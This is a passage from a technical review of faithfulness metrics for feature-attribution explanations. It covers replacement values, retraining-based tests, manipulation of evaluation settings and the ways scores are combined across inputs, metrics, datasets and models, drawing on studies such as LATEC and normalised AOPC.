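AOPC and comprehensiveness therefore assess each response in the same way and differ only in the inputs they compare.

For their proof that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can contradict one another, Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features, here called A to D. Its score is 20 when all four are present. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, removing B alone by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. They then compare three explanations, using the two highest-ranked features of each as its rationale:

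| Explanation | Attributions for A, B, C, D | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity here removes one feature at a time. Explanation 1 predicts all four drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero. Explanation 2 is wrong by 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity is the mean of the squares, 25.5. But sufficiency ranks explanation 2 higher, because B and C alone give the model a score of 7, a loss of 13, whereas A and B alone give it only 1, a loss of 19. The ranking reverses because A contributes a great deal alongside the other features and very little with B alone.

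This model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score, and all three metrics use the same replacement value. The proof shows that reversals can happen, but not how often they happen with real models.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because a rationale may mean either that the prediction depends on the selected features or that those features are enough to produce it. One claim can be true when the other is false, so better measurement would not remove the conflicts, and an evaluator has to decide which claim is meant before choosing a metric. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the replacement value is part of the claim or only a technique for removing the feature. If it is part of the claim, different replacement values correspond to different questions, which may well have different answers. If it is only a technique, a ranking that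 changes with the replacement value is unreliable.

### When the purpose determines the replacement value

In consumer credit, the value that replaces a removed feature can be part of what the explanation claims. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons given in a notice of refusal. The procedure replaces the applicant's values with those of an approved reference applicant, in every possible order, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among factors such as credit history. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares.

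The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference applicant near the approval threshold. The official interpretation of the US regulation supports this choice, since one of its two example methods compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark. Nair and colleagues' procedure also allows it, but their illustration uses a stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every measure.

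Knowing the purpose of the notice is not enough to decide how to treat features that act together. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination, while a past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method gives 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

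Testing each factor alone is also unreliable. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are bad. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit.

### Why removing a feature is difficult

A photograph has no equivalent of the applicant who just qualified. An image classifier requires a full grid of numbers, so removing a pixel means replacing it with something else. A text classifier accepts shorter inputs, but deleting "acting" and "superb" from the film review leaves "The plot drags but the is", which is unlike what reviewers write.

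The model's score on this altered input may drop because the model has lost the information in the removed features or because it responds unpredictably to an out-of-distribution input. The metric is meant to detect the first effect but cannot separate it from the second. A replacement can also change the input too little. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, point out that setting pixels to zero may have no effect on images with a black background.

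The replacement value affects the ranking even if the model behaves perfectly on unusual inputs. In a hypothetical example, a linear model scores a two-pixel image as 3a + b, where a and b are the pixel values. An image with a = 0.6 and b = 0.9 scores 2.7.

| Replacement value | Drop from removing a | Drop from removing b | Deletion score if a goes first | Deletion score if b goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
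| Black (0) | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.20 | 2.15 |

Lower deletion scores are better, so an explanation that ranks feature a first scores better when removed features are replaced with black and worse when they are replaced with grey. Integrated gradients gives a and b attributions of 1.8 and 0.9 with a black reference image, and 0.3 and 0.4 with a grey one. Each version therefore scores better when the metric's replacement value matches its reference image.

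Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that four methods get the best possible deletion and insertion scores on any linear model when removed features are replaced with zero. The methods are integrated gradients, RISE, occlusion (which removes one feature at a time) and the gradient multiplied by the input.

Their second case adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. They conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, are now optimal. This seems to contain a sign error. The noise raises each feature by 0.5 on average, so perturbing the features with the largest positive weights first raises the model's score, and reversing the gradient's order gives the best deletion score. Their main conclusion still holds, because the best order still differs from the best order when removed features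 are set to zero.

### What happens in deep networks

Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, a standard image network, using over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet. They repeated the deletion test with 11 replacements:

- a single colour: zero, a random colour, the mean or median colour of the dataset, or the mean colour of the image
- uniform or Gaussian noise
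- the removed pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- a version of the image with either the magnitudes or the phases of its spatial frequencies scrambled

The ranking under deletion depended heavily on what replaced the removed features. The ranking under insertion, computed from 14,000 explanations, was much more stable. On a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the deletion ranking was just as unreliable and the insertion ranking was somewhat less stable.

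The linear proofs give no reason for insertion to depend less on the replacement than deletion does, so Picard and colleagues looked for another cause of insertion's stability. At each step, they measured how far the altered image was from its nearest neighbour among the training images, in the network's internal representation. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to it. Insertion's stability therefore does not by itself show that it is the better metric.

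They argue that insertion is stable because it mostly measures how the network handles strange images. In their account, insertion starts from an image unlike any the network has seen, and the methods that restore a recognisable image in the fewest steps score best, whatever replacement value is used. The finding supports the preference for deletion in *Making Sense of Dependence*, but only if a suitable replacement value exists.

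Picard and colleagues looked for a pixel replacement that removes information, measured by the fall in the network's raw class scores, and also keeps the image close to the training data. None of the usual candidates met both requirements, and those that did better on one did worse on the other. Flat or noisy replacements are also not neutral, because the ResNet50 assigned most images made entirely of replacement pixels to a class with high confidence.

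Filling the gap with a realistic generated background can instead penalise a faithful explanation by restoring the features that were removed. If a network recognises a husky by the snow around it, a faithful explanation marks the snow. The generative model then fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the photograph, so the network's husky score stays high and the explanation does badly. In another example, removing a random selection of pixels and removing a structured one led to nearly the same reconstruction, so the two selections would get similar deletion scores.

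Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more consistent ranking. Picard and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods with 10 ways of replacing removed features, and found that this difference still depended on the replacement. They think Blücher and colleagues saw more stability because they had not tried replacements that remove a lot of information.

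The paper proposes computing a replacement image for each network. An optimiser starts with the average frequency magnitudes of the training images and adjusts the phases to bring the activations entering the network's last layer as close to zero as possible. This image removed more information than the usual replacements and stayed closer to the training data.

The optimiser targets almost the same quantity that the information measure records, which makes the result less impressive. Picard and colleagues also acknowledge that the optimiser may not find the best image. Each network gets a different replacement image, which makes scores harder to compare across networks. The better trade-off between the two properties is encouraging, but it does not show that the resulting ranking of explanation methods is more accurate.

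### Retraining the model

Another approach is to keep the crude replacement but train a new model on the altered images. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes and analyses the procedure. The evaluator computes an attribution for every image, replaces the top-ranked share of pixels in each, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures its accuracy, then repeats this for larger shares. A steep fall in accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method.

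The altered images are no longer out of distribution for the new classifier, but the accuracy measured is that classifier's, not that of the model being explained. Suppose the original model recognises cars only by their bodywork, though the road beneath them would work equally well. A faithful explanation marks the bodywork. When the bodywork is removed, the new classifier learns to use the road, accuracy stays high, and the faithful explanation scores badly. ROAR therefore measures how much useful information remains in the data, which is relevant to someone choosing features but less informative about what the original model did. For a related reason, Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their scheme, which covers only tests of a fixed model.

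Another fault, which Rong and colleagues found, is that the new classifier can learn from the shape of the removed region. In their example, the classifier must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so the evaluator blanks out the left side of some images and the right side of others, and the new classifier only needs to locate the blank patch to solve the task.

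To analyse this they use mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the amount of information that X provides about Y. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels the evaluator removed, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side largely determines how accurate the new classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would still add to the altered image. If the removed pixels have a recognisable colour, the mask can be recovered exactly from the altered image, and the third term is zero. In the left-or-right task, the object is gone, so the first term is also zero, but the mask provides one bit. That is enough to classify every image correctly, so ROAR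 gives a perfect explanation the worst possible result.

They propose making the mask hard to detect, so that the third term cancels the second. Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), uses noisy linear imputation, which estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. They report that with this filling, rankings are much more consistent between removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first, and that retraining no longer makes a significant difference. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99 per cent and means that the test uses the original model.

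Consistency is an improvement on earlier practice. Rong and colleagues cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found low agreement among metrics that do not retrain the model. But two removal orders can agree and both be wrong. Filling a pixel from its neighbours also brings back some of the husky problem, because a removed patch of snow surrounded by snow will still look like snow. ROAD probably works best when the important features are small or differ sharply from their surroundings.

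*F-Fidelity* (2024) is a compromise between retraining the model and leaving it unchanged. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random parts masked, so that the copy learns to handle missing features. The masks don't depend on the class or on any explanation, which avoids the leak in ROAR, and the same copy can be used to evaluate every method being compared.

*F-Fidelity* tests its metric on explanation methods made progressively worse by random changes, so the correct ranking is known in advance. Across images, time series and text, the metric recovered this ranking better than existing metrics did. This is stronger evidence than consistency, but telling an explanation from noisier versions of itself may be easier than comparing two different methods, which can fail in different ways. The scores also come from a fine-tuned copy of the model, which may have learned to rely on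 different features than the original does.

### Keeping the same amount of information

When a metric uses attributions to decide how much of the input to remove, as well as which parts, explanation methods can score differently because the metric removed more for one than for another. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in two metrics for language models that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

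The metrics, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that Zhao and Shan designed to avoid harsh deletions. Soft-NS keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It sets the vectors of the other tokens to zero and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. Soft-NC does the reverse, so tokens with high attributions are the most likely to be removed.

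A method that gives high scores to everything will keep more of the text under Soft-NS, and the model's output will naturally change less. Huang and Chan demonstrated the effect on IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model:

| Source of scores | Expected number of words kept | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
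| Grad-ELLM (their own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat all six established methods in the comparison, apparently because they kept far more words.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target. For example, four words with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 average 0.5. If the target is 0.3, α is 2, and the scores become 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. The order stays the same, but every method now keeps 30 per cent of the words on average. The evaluator repeats this for targets from 5 to 95 per cent and takes the area under the resulting curve.

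With this correction, random scores fell to last place for sufficiency on IMDb with both Llama and a second model, Mistral-7B. The comprehensiveness results are less reassuring, because random scores came first for one model and second for the other on SST2, a dataset of short film-review excerpts. Huang and Chan note that the methods generally outperform random scores only when the target is above about 50 per cent. They are unsure whether this is because the attributions are poor or because the model needs context.

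Grad-ELLM, introduced in the same paper, had the best average comprehensiveness score on both models. On one model, this lead depends on a single dataset, BoolQ, where scores reached 2.4, compared with less than 1 on the other four datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average on that model drops from first to fourth.

The correction makes the comparison between methods fairer but, as Huang and Chan acknowledge, it does not deal with out-of-distribution inputs, because a sentence with some word vectors set to zero is still unlike natural text. They also let the evaluator choose whether the model recomputes its attention on the altered text or uses frozen attention from the original run. Freezing the attention stays closer to the computation that produced the original output, while recomputing it includes the model's adjustment to the missing words.

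The remedies therefore produce scores from different models, and these scores measure different things:

| Remedy | Model that produces the score | What the score measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | New classifiers trained on altered images | Whether the remaining pixels are enough to learn the classes | A training run for every method and share removed |
| ROAD | The original | Loss of accuracy when the filling blends in with its surroundings | Neighbouring pixels may restore what the evaluator removed |
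| *F-Fidelity* | A fine-tuned copy | Response of a model accustomed to missing features | The copy may rely on different features |
| Fixed share of words kept | The original | Change in output when every method keeps equally many words on average | Zeroed word vectors are still unnatural |

### Choosing settings to get the desired winner

Someone who wants a particular method to win can choose evaluation settings that favour it. Wickstrøm and colleagues treat this as an attack on the evaluation. They collected settings that are common in the literature: three sizes for the group of pixels removed at each step, three replacements for those pixels (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blurring), and attributions with or without normalisation. They then searched the 18 combinations, any of which a reviewer would probably accept, for the one that most favoured a chosen method over its rivals.

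The search covered three methods: layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the gradient, and KernelSHAP, the general form of SHAP. The score was the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three win:

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (common settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
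| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

A reader who saw only one row would have no reason to suspect the attack. But it did not always succeed, even with all 18 combinations to search. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the search could make LRP or the gradient win but not KernelSHAP. On FashionMNIST and ImageNet, the gradient always ranked first, though its lead over the runner-up on ImageNet shrank from 3.8 points to 0.5.

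Wickstrøm and colleagues also improved the score of one method at a time, but these improvements look larger than they are. On MNIST, for example, they reduced LRP's score from 25.20 to 7.86. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so removing 28 at a time takes 28 steps and removing 56 at a time takes 14. The size of the scores suggests that the area is a sum of model outputs, one for each step. If so, halving the number of steps would roughly halve the score even if the explanation stayed the same. This does not affect the comparisons between methods, because all three use the same settings within each row.

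The Mean Resilience Rank is a proposed defence against choosing settings that favour a particular method. It averages each method's rank over every combination of settings, so a single favourable combination counts for only one eighteenth of the result. The gradient had come first under the common settings on three of the four datasets, but it had the worst average rank on all four. Over all datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41, where lower is better. The ranks varied so much between settings, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.31, that the difference between LRP and KernelSHAP means little.

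The defence requires 18 evaluations instead of one, and more if the researcher adds settings. Ranks also don't show how large the differences between methods are, and they depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Wickstrøm and colleagues admit that someone must still choose which settings to include, and that a bad choice could make manipulation easier.

Averaging also assumes that all the settings are equally good ways of measuring the same thing. This is reasonable for two kinds of noise if nobody has a reason to prefer one. It would be a mistake in the credit example, where averaging over many reference applicants would include comparisons unrelated to why the lender said no.

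## How scores are combined across inputs, metrics and datasets

The Mean Resilience Rank adds an average over settings to scores that are already averages. A method's deletion score is normally averaged over the removal steps for each input, then over inputs, and many studies also combine results from several metrics, datasets and models. Researchers who combine the same raw scores in different ways can therefore disagree about which method is best.

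### Steps within a curve

Most of the criteria compared by Shanklin and colleagues average the model's responses to different removals. The average does not show how the response changed from one removal to the next. Suppose removing the top one, two and three words lowers a probability by 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 under method P's ranking, and by 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 under method Q's. Both methods average 0.6, but P is better for a user who will read only the top word and Q for one who will read all three.

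The choice of steps also gives some parts of the curve more weight. Three of ERASER's five steps remove a tenth of the text or less. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) removes words one at a time until none are left, so only about a tenth of its steps fall in that range.

Removing every word makes the score depend on the length of the text. Edin and colleagues suspect that models rely on only a few words of a long text, in which case most removal steps change nothing. In an invented example, three words matter and removing each lowers the probability by another 0.3:

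| Position of the three words in the ranking | AOPC, 10-word text | AOPC, 100-word text |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.81 | 0.891 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0.54 | 0.864 |

The same mistake lowers a method's score by 0.27 on the short text and by 0.027 on the long one. When an evaluator averages over both texts, the short one largely determines which method ranks first.

A step can also remove different amounts of the input for different methods. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations made of single words with explanations made of longer spans. The top three spans usually contain more than three words, so the paper adjusts the number of items until every method perturbs the same number of tokens. Its metrics record only whether the predicted label changes, as 0 or 1, and average these values over thresholds and then over inputs. A comprehensiveness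 of 0.4 could mean that the label changed at 40 per cent of the thresholds on every input, or at every threshold on 40 per cent of the inputs and at none on the rest.

### Inputs

The usual rule over inputs is again the mean. Suppose that two methods get these scores on three inputs, where higher is better:

| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Mean | Median | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
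| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 2 |

A has the higher mean, but B scores higher on two of the three inputs. The mean indicates which method is likely to have the higher average score over many inputs. The median is a method's middle score across the inputs. The number of wins indicates which method is more likely to score higher on the next input.

*Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) recommends summarising wins with the Bradley–Terry model. The model gives each system a strength λ, sets the probability that A beats B to λ(A) / (λ(A) + λ(B)), and chooses the strengths that best fit the observed wins. With only two systems, each system's strength is its number of wins, so here B would beat A with probability 2/3.

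Counting wins also keeps the scores paired by input, while the mean and the median discard the pairing. If A scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on five inputs and B scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 on the same inputs, their means and medians are identical, but B is better on four of the five.

Peyrard and colleagues recalculated 296 comparisons of systems for summarising, translation, image captioning and dialogue. In about 30 per cent of them, the choice between mean, median and Bradley–Terry changed which system ranked first. The percentage may differ for explanation methods, which they did not study, but anyone who scores several explanation methods on the same inputs faces the same choice.

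Peyrard and colleagues also argue that when the mean and the count of wins disagree, anyone who trusts the mean must believe that the better system loses on most inputs. This is less convincing for explanations, because a hospital might reasonably prefer a method that is slightly worse on routine scans but much better on the few where other methods fail. But that preference only makes sense if the size of a score difference is meaningful. Comprehensiveness scores, for instance, can be larger where the model was more confident, so the mean gives those inputs more influence, while a count of wins treats all inputs alike. Reporting both requires no extra experiments.

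### Metrics

Averaging raw scores over metrics fails because metrics have different scales and directions. The four-feature model that Shanklin and colleagues constructed shows how badly. Its three explanations scored 14, 15 and 19 on comprehensiveness (higher is better) and 0, 25.5 and 28 on infidelity (lower is better). An evaluator could try to combine them in several ways:

| Rule | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 | Winner |
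|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness minus infidelity | 14 | −10.5 | −9 | 1 |
| The same, with the model's score and the attributions divided by ten | 1.4 | 1.245 | 1.62 | 3 |
| Mean after min–max normalisation | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 1 and 3 tie |
| The same, with a very poor fourth explanation in the comparison | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 3 |
| Mean rank | 2 | 2 | 2 | All tie |

Dividing the model's score by ten changes only its unit, yet it changes which explanation method has the best combined score. Infidelity is a squared error, so it shrinks a hundredfold, while comprehensiveness shrinks tenfold.

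Min–max normalisation removes the units by subtracting the lowest score on a metric and dividing by the range, so that the scores run from 0 to 1. If lower scores are better, it then subtracts each normalised score from 1. However, the range depends on the highest and lowest scores. In the fourth row, the additional explanation has a comprehensiveness of 14 and an infidelity of 280. The 280 makes the range so large that the other infidelity scores are almost equal after normalisation, so comprehensiveness decides the result.

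Ranks avoid both problems but discard the size of the differences between scores. Explanation 2 is close to the worst on both metrics, but its mean rank is as good as the others'.

Because a method's rank depends on which other methods are in the comparison, adding a method can reverse the order of two others. If three metrics rank X above Y and two rank Y above X, X has the better mean rank (1.4 against 1.6). Suppose a method Z is then added, which the first three metrics rank last and the other two rank between Y and X. The mean rank of X rises to 1.8 while that of Y stays at 1.6, so Y now has the better mean rank, although no metric has changed its order of X and Y.

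Summing or averaging ranks is a voting rule called the Borda count. *What are the best systems?* (2022) instead recommends the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees with the individual rankings on the fewest pairs in total. In the example with Z, it keeps X ahead of Y. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of systems grows. *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (2022) therefore uses the Borda count as an approximation.

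None of these rules deals with near-duplicate metrics. If three of six metrics measure almost the same property, that property gets half the votes.

### LATEC: 17 methods under 20 metrics

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, a benchmark large enough to show how much these choices matter. It covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity. The inputs are images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds (objects represented as points in space). Each kind of input has three datasets and three networks (two convolutional networks and a transformer). Some methods do not apply in every case, which leaves 7,560 combinations of method, metric, dataset and network. Each combination is scored on 50 inputs, giving 378,000 scores in total.

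Klein and colleagues object to the common practice of choosing a few metrics, normalising the scores and averaging them, citing Li, Du and colleagues' *M4* as one example. With so few metrics, a single unusual one can decide the result, and the average hides disagreement between metrics. Klein and colleagues add that the metrics in *M4* and several other studies mostly work in similar ways and so tend to produce similar rankings.

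Their own procedure combines metrics only after ranking the methods on each one. For each metric, they normalise the scores, take the median over the 50 inputs, average these medians over the nine pairs of dataset and network, and rank the methods. They then average the ranks over the metrics for one criterion, such as faithfulness, and report the standard deviation beside the mean.

These are the results for some of the methods on images, where 1 is the best rank and 17 the worst:

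| Method | Mean faithfulness rank | Standard deviation | Best and worst faithfulness rank | Mean robustness rank | Mean complexity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 3.1 | 1, 12 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Expected gradients | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1, 11 | 4.2 | 17.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.5 | 3.8 | 1, 13 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| LRP attention | 7.5 | 6.0 | 1, 17 | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| Occlusion | 9.3 | 5.1 | 2, 16 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
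| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 12.5 | 4.0 | 1, 16 | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 14.3 | 2.7 | 8, 17 | 14.5 | 14.3 |

Integrated gradients and LRP attention, which filters attention weights by their relevance to the predicted class, both have a mean faithfulness rank of 7.5. But LRP attention ranks first on three metrics and 16th or 17th on three others, so almost none of its individual ranks are close to 7.5.

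Klein and colleagues measured the disagreement by testing whether a method's ranks from different faithfulness metrics varied significantly less than random ranks would. On images, this was true in 44 per cent of cases on average. It was always true for expected gradients and never for occlusion.

They trace some of the disagreement to similarities between methods and metrics. Occlusion, as applied here, replaces whole regions of the image, and it ranks third under region perturbation, the metric of Samek and colleagues, which also replaces whole regions. It ranks 16th under pixel flipping and 15th under deletion, which remove much smaller groups of pixels.

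#### What the ranking supports

Klein and colleagues recommend expected gradients as a first choice. This method resembles integrated gradients but averages over many reference inputs drawn from data, so the user does not have to pick one. Their results only partly support their claim that it is among the best for both faithfulness and robustness across all kinds of input. For faithfulness, DeepLIFT SHAP has a better mean rank on images, and expected gradients ties for eighth out of 14 on point clouds.

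Its lead in robustness on images comes largely from near-duplicates. Three of the six robustness metrics measure relative stability, comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the input, in the network's internal representation or in its output. All three put expected gradients first, while the other three put it sixth, seventh and ninth. Counting the relative-stability metrics as one (by averaging their ranks) changes the means as follows:

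| Method | Mean robustness rank, six metrics | Mean robustness rank, relative stability counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 4.2 | 5.75 |
| Raw attention | 6.5 | 8.75 |
| Guided backpropagation | 8.0 | 6.33 |

Expected gradients still comes first, by a smaller margin, but raw attention and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) change places.

For medical scans, each of the 17 methods has the same rank under three faithfulness metrics, including Faithfulness Correlation. Ranks 3 to 8 also follow the order in which the paper lists the methods. Three different formulas are unlikely to produce identical ranks, so the ranks may reflect tied or missing scores. Including these metrics changes the method with the best mean rank from DeepLIFT to the gradient multiplied by the input.

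Combining the three criteria would change the conclusion much more. Expected gradients comes last on complexity for images, and a simple average of its three mean ranks would put it tenth of 17. Klein and colleagues keep the criteria separate and distrust the complexity metrics, even though these agree almost perfectly with each other. All three complexity metrics treat each pixel independently, so they give better scores to a few scattered pixels than to a compact region that a person would find simpler. Schiller and colleagues warn against relying on faithfulness alone, because earlier work has questioned faithfulness metrics too. Reporting the criteria separately takes both concerns into account.

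#### Differences from earlier studies

Klein and colleagues compared their image results with 18 earlier studies, none of which included expected gradients. Findings on Grad-CAM were contradictory in those studies. In LATEC, Grad-CAM's faithfulness is average and its robustness is good on images, but both are poor on medical scans.

LATEC contradicts earlier findings that KernelSHAP is faithful and robust, that layer-wise relevance propagation is faithful, and that integrated gradients is not. For KernelSHAP, Klein and colleagues point out that the study by Bhatt and colleagues used smaller images. LATEC also groups the pixels into a coarse grid for this method and uses only ten samples, which probably worsens KernelSHAP's results.

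Samek and colleagues had found relevance propagation better than the gradient on all three of their datasets, but on LATEC's version of their metric, the gradient ranks 14th and relevance propagation 15th. The two studies used different networks and propagation rules, so this reversal does not show that either is wrong.

Klein and colleagues describe their procedure as more robust than averaging scores. They did not test it on models whose correct explanations are known, so its rankings may be more stable without being more accurate. The final step still averages over metrics, although readers can use the standard deviation to tell when to distrust that average.

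### Datasets

When combining scores across datasets, the evaluator's main choice is whether to give equal weight to each input or to each dataset. Suppose method A's mean score is better than method B's by 0.01 on a dataset with 9,000 inputs, and B's is better by 0.05 on a dataset with 1,000. A wins by 0.004 if the evaluator pools the inputs, but B wins by 0.02 if the evaluator averages the two datasets' means.

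Deletion scores may also differ in scale between datasets. Klein and colleagues explain that when an image becomes too damaged to recognise, the probability in a two-class task settles near 0.5, while in a task with many classes it falls towards zero. The area under the curve will therefore be larger in the two-class task, whichever method produced the ranking.

They report that the rankings generally transfer well between datasets and networks, except those of Grad-CAM, its relatives and relevance propagation, which depend more on the network. On images, for example, Grad-CAM ranks third in faithfulness with convolutional networks but only in the middle with transformers. Occlusion also varies considerably, with an average faithfulness rank of 5 on a dataset of organ scans and 13 on one of blood vessels. Its overall rank on medical scans does not show this difference.

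### Models

Some studies use AOPC to compare how faithful two models' explanations are, for instance after a new training procedure. Edin and colleagues found eleven such comparisons at leading machine-learning venues and argue that the scores do not support them, because the best and worst possible AOPC differ from model to model.

Four small models illustrate this. Each takes four features that are either 0 or 1 and returns 1 when all four are present. Removing a feature sets it to 0.

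| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Weighted sum, weights 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 if feature 1 *or* 2 is present, plus 0.3 if 3 *or* 4 is | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 if features 1 *and* 2 are present, plus 0.3 if 3 *and* 4 are | 0.65 | 0.925 |

For a weighted sum, the weights are the correct attributions. Removing features from largest weight to smallest lowers the more evenly weighted model's output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the model that relies mostly on one feature, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, and the scores differ only because one model spreads its reliance over more features. The gap is more extreme between the "or" and "and" models, where even the *worst* ordering for the "and" model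 scores higher than the best ordering for the "or" model.

Edin and colleagues searched every order of removal for short Yelp reviews and found that the highest possible AOPC also differs between real models. It was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

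Their remedy rescales each score by the limits for that model and input:

Normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Suppose one explanation scores 0.70 on the evenly weighted model and another scores 0.75 on the model dominated by one feature. Their normalised scores are 0.80 and 0.73, so their ranking reverses.

Finding the exact limits requires trying every ordering, which is feasible only for texts of up to about a dozen words. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orderings one word at a time and keeps only the B most promising at each step. A B of 5 was enough for most datasets, but the AG News articles needed 1,000. Even with B at 5, a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes on a fast graphics processor.

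They then compared rankings before and after normalisation, using Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means that nothing changed:

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
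| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of explanation methods, though not for sufficiency on SNLI. Edin and colleagues therefore consider it unnecessary when a study compares methods on a single model. Skipping it is safe for a single input, where rescaling cannot change the order of the methods. Rescaling can change the order when scores are averaged over many inputs, because inputs with a narrow range between their limits gain influence on the average. For example, if an input's limits are 0.50 and 0.51, a difference of 0.005 becomes 0.5.

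Differences between models remained after normalisation. On Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model violates the simplifying assumptions behind attribution methods, such as independence between features, but have not tested this.

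### What a reader needs to redo the aggregation

Readers can try other ways of summarising the scores only if the study publishes every score, labelled by input, method, metric, dataset and model. Klein and colleagues released all 378,000 of their scores and the heatmaps. They advise against saving heatmaps at reduced numerical precision, because in their experiments even 32-bit storage turned some maps into zeros and some scores into undefined values.

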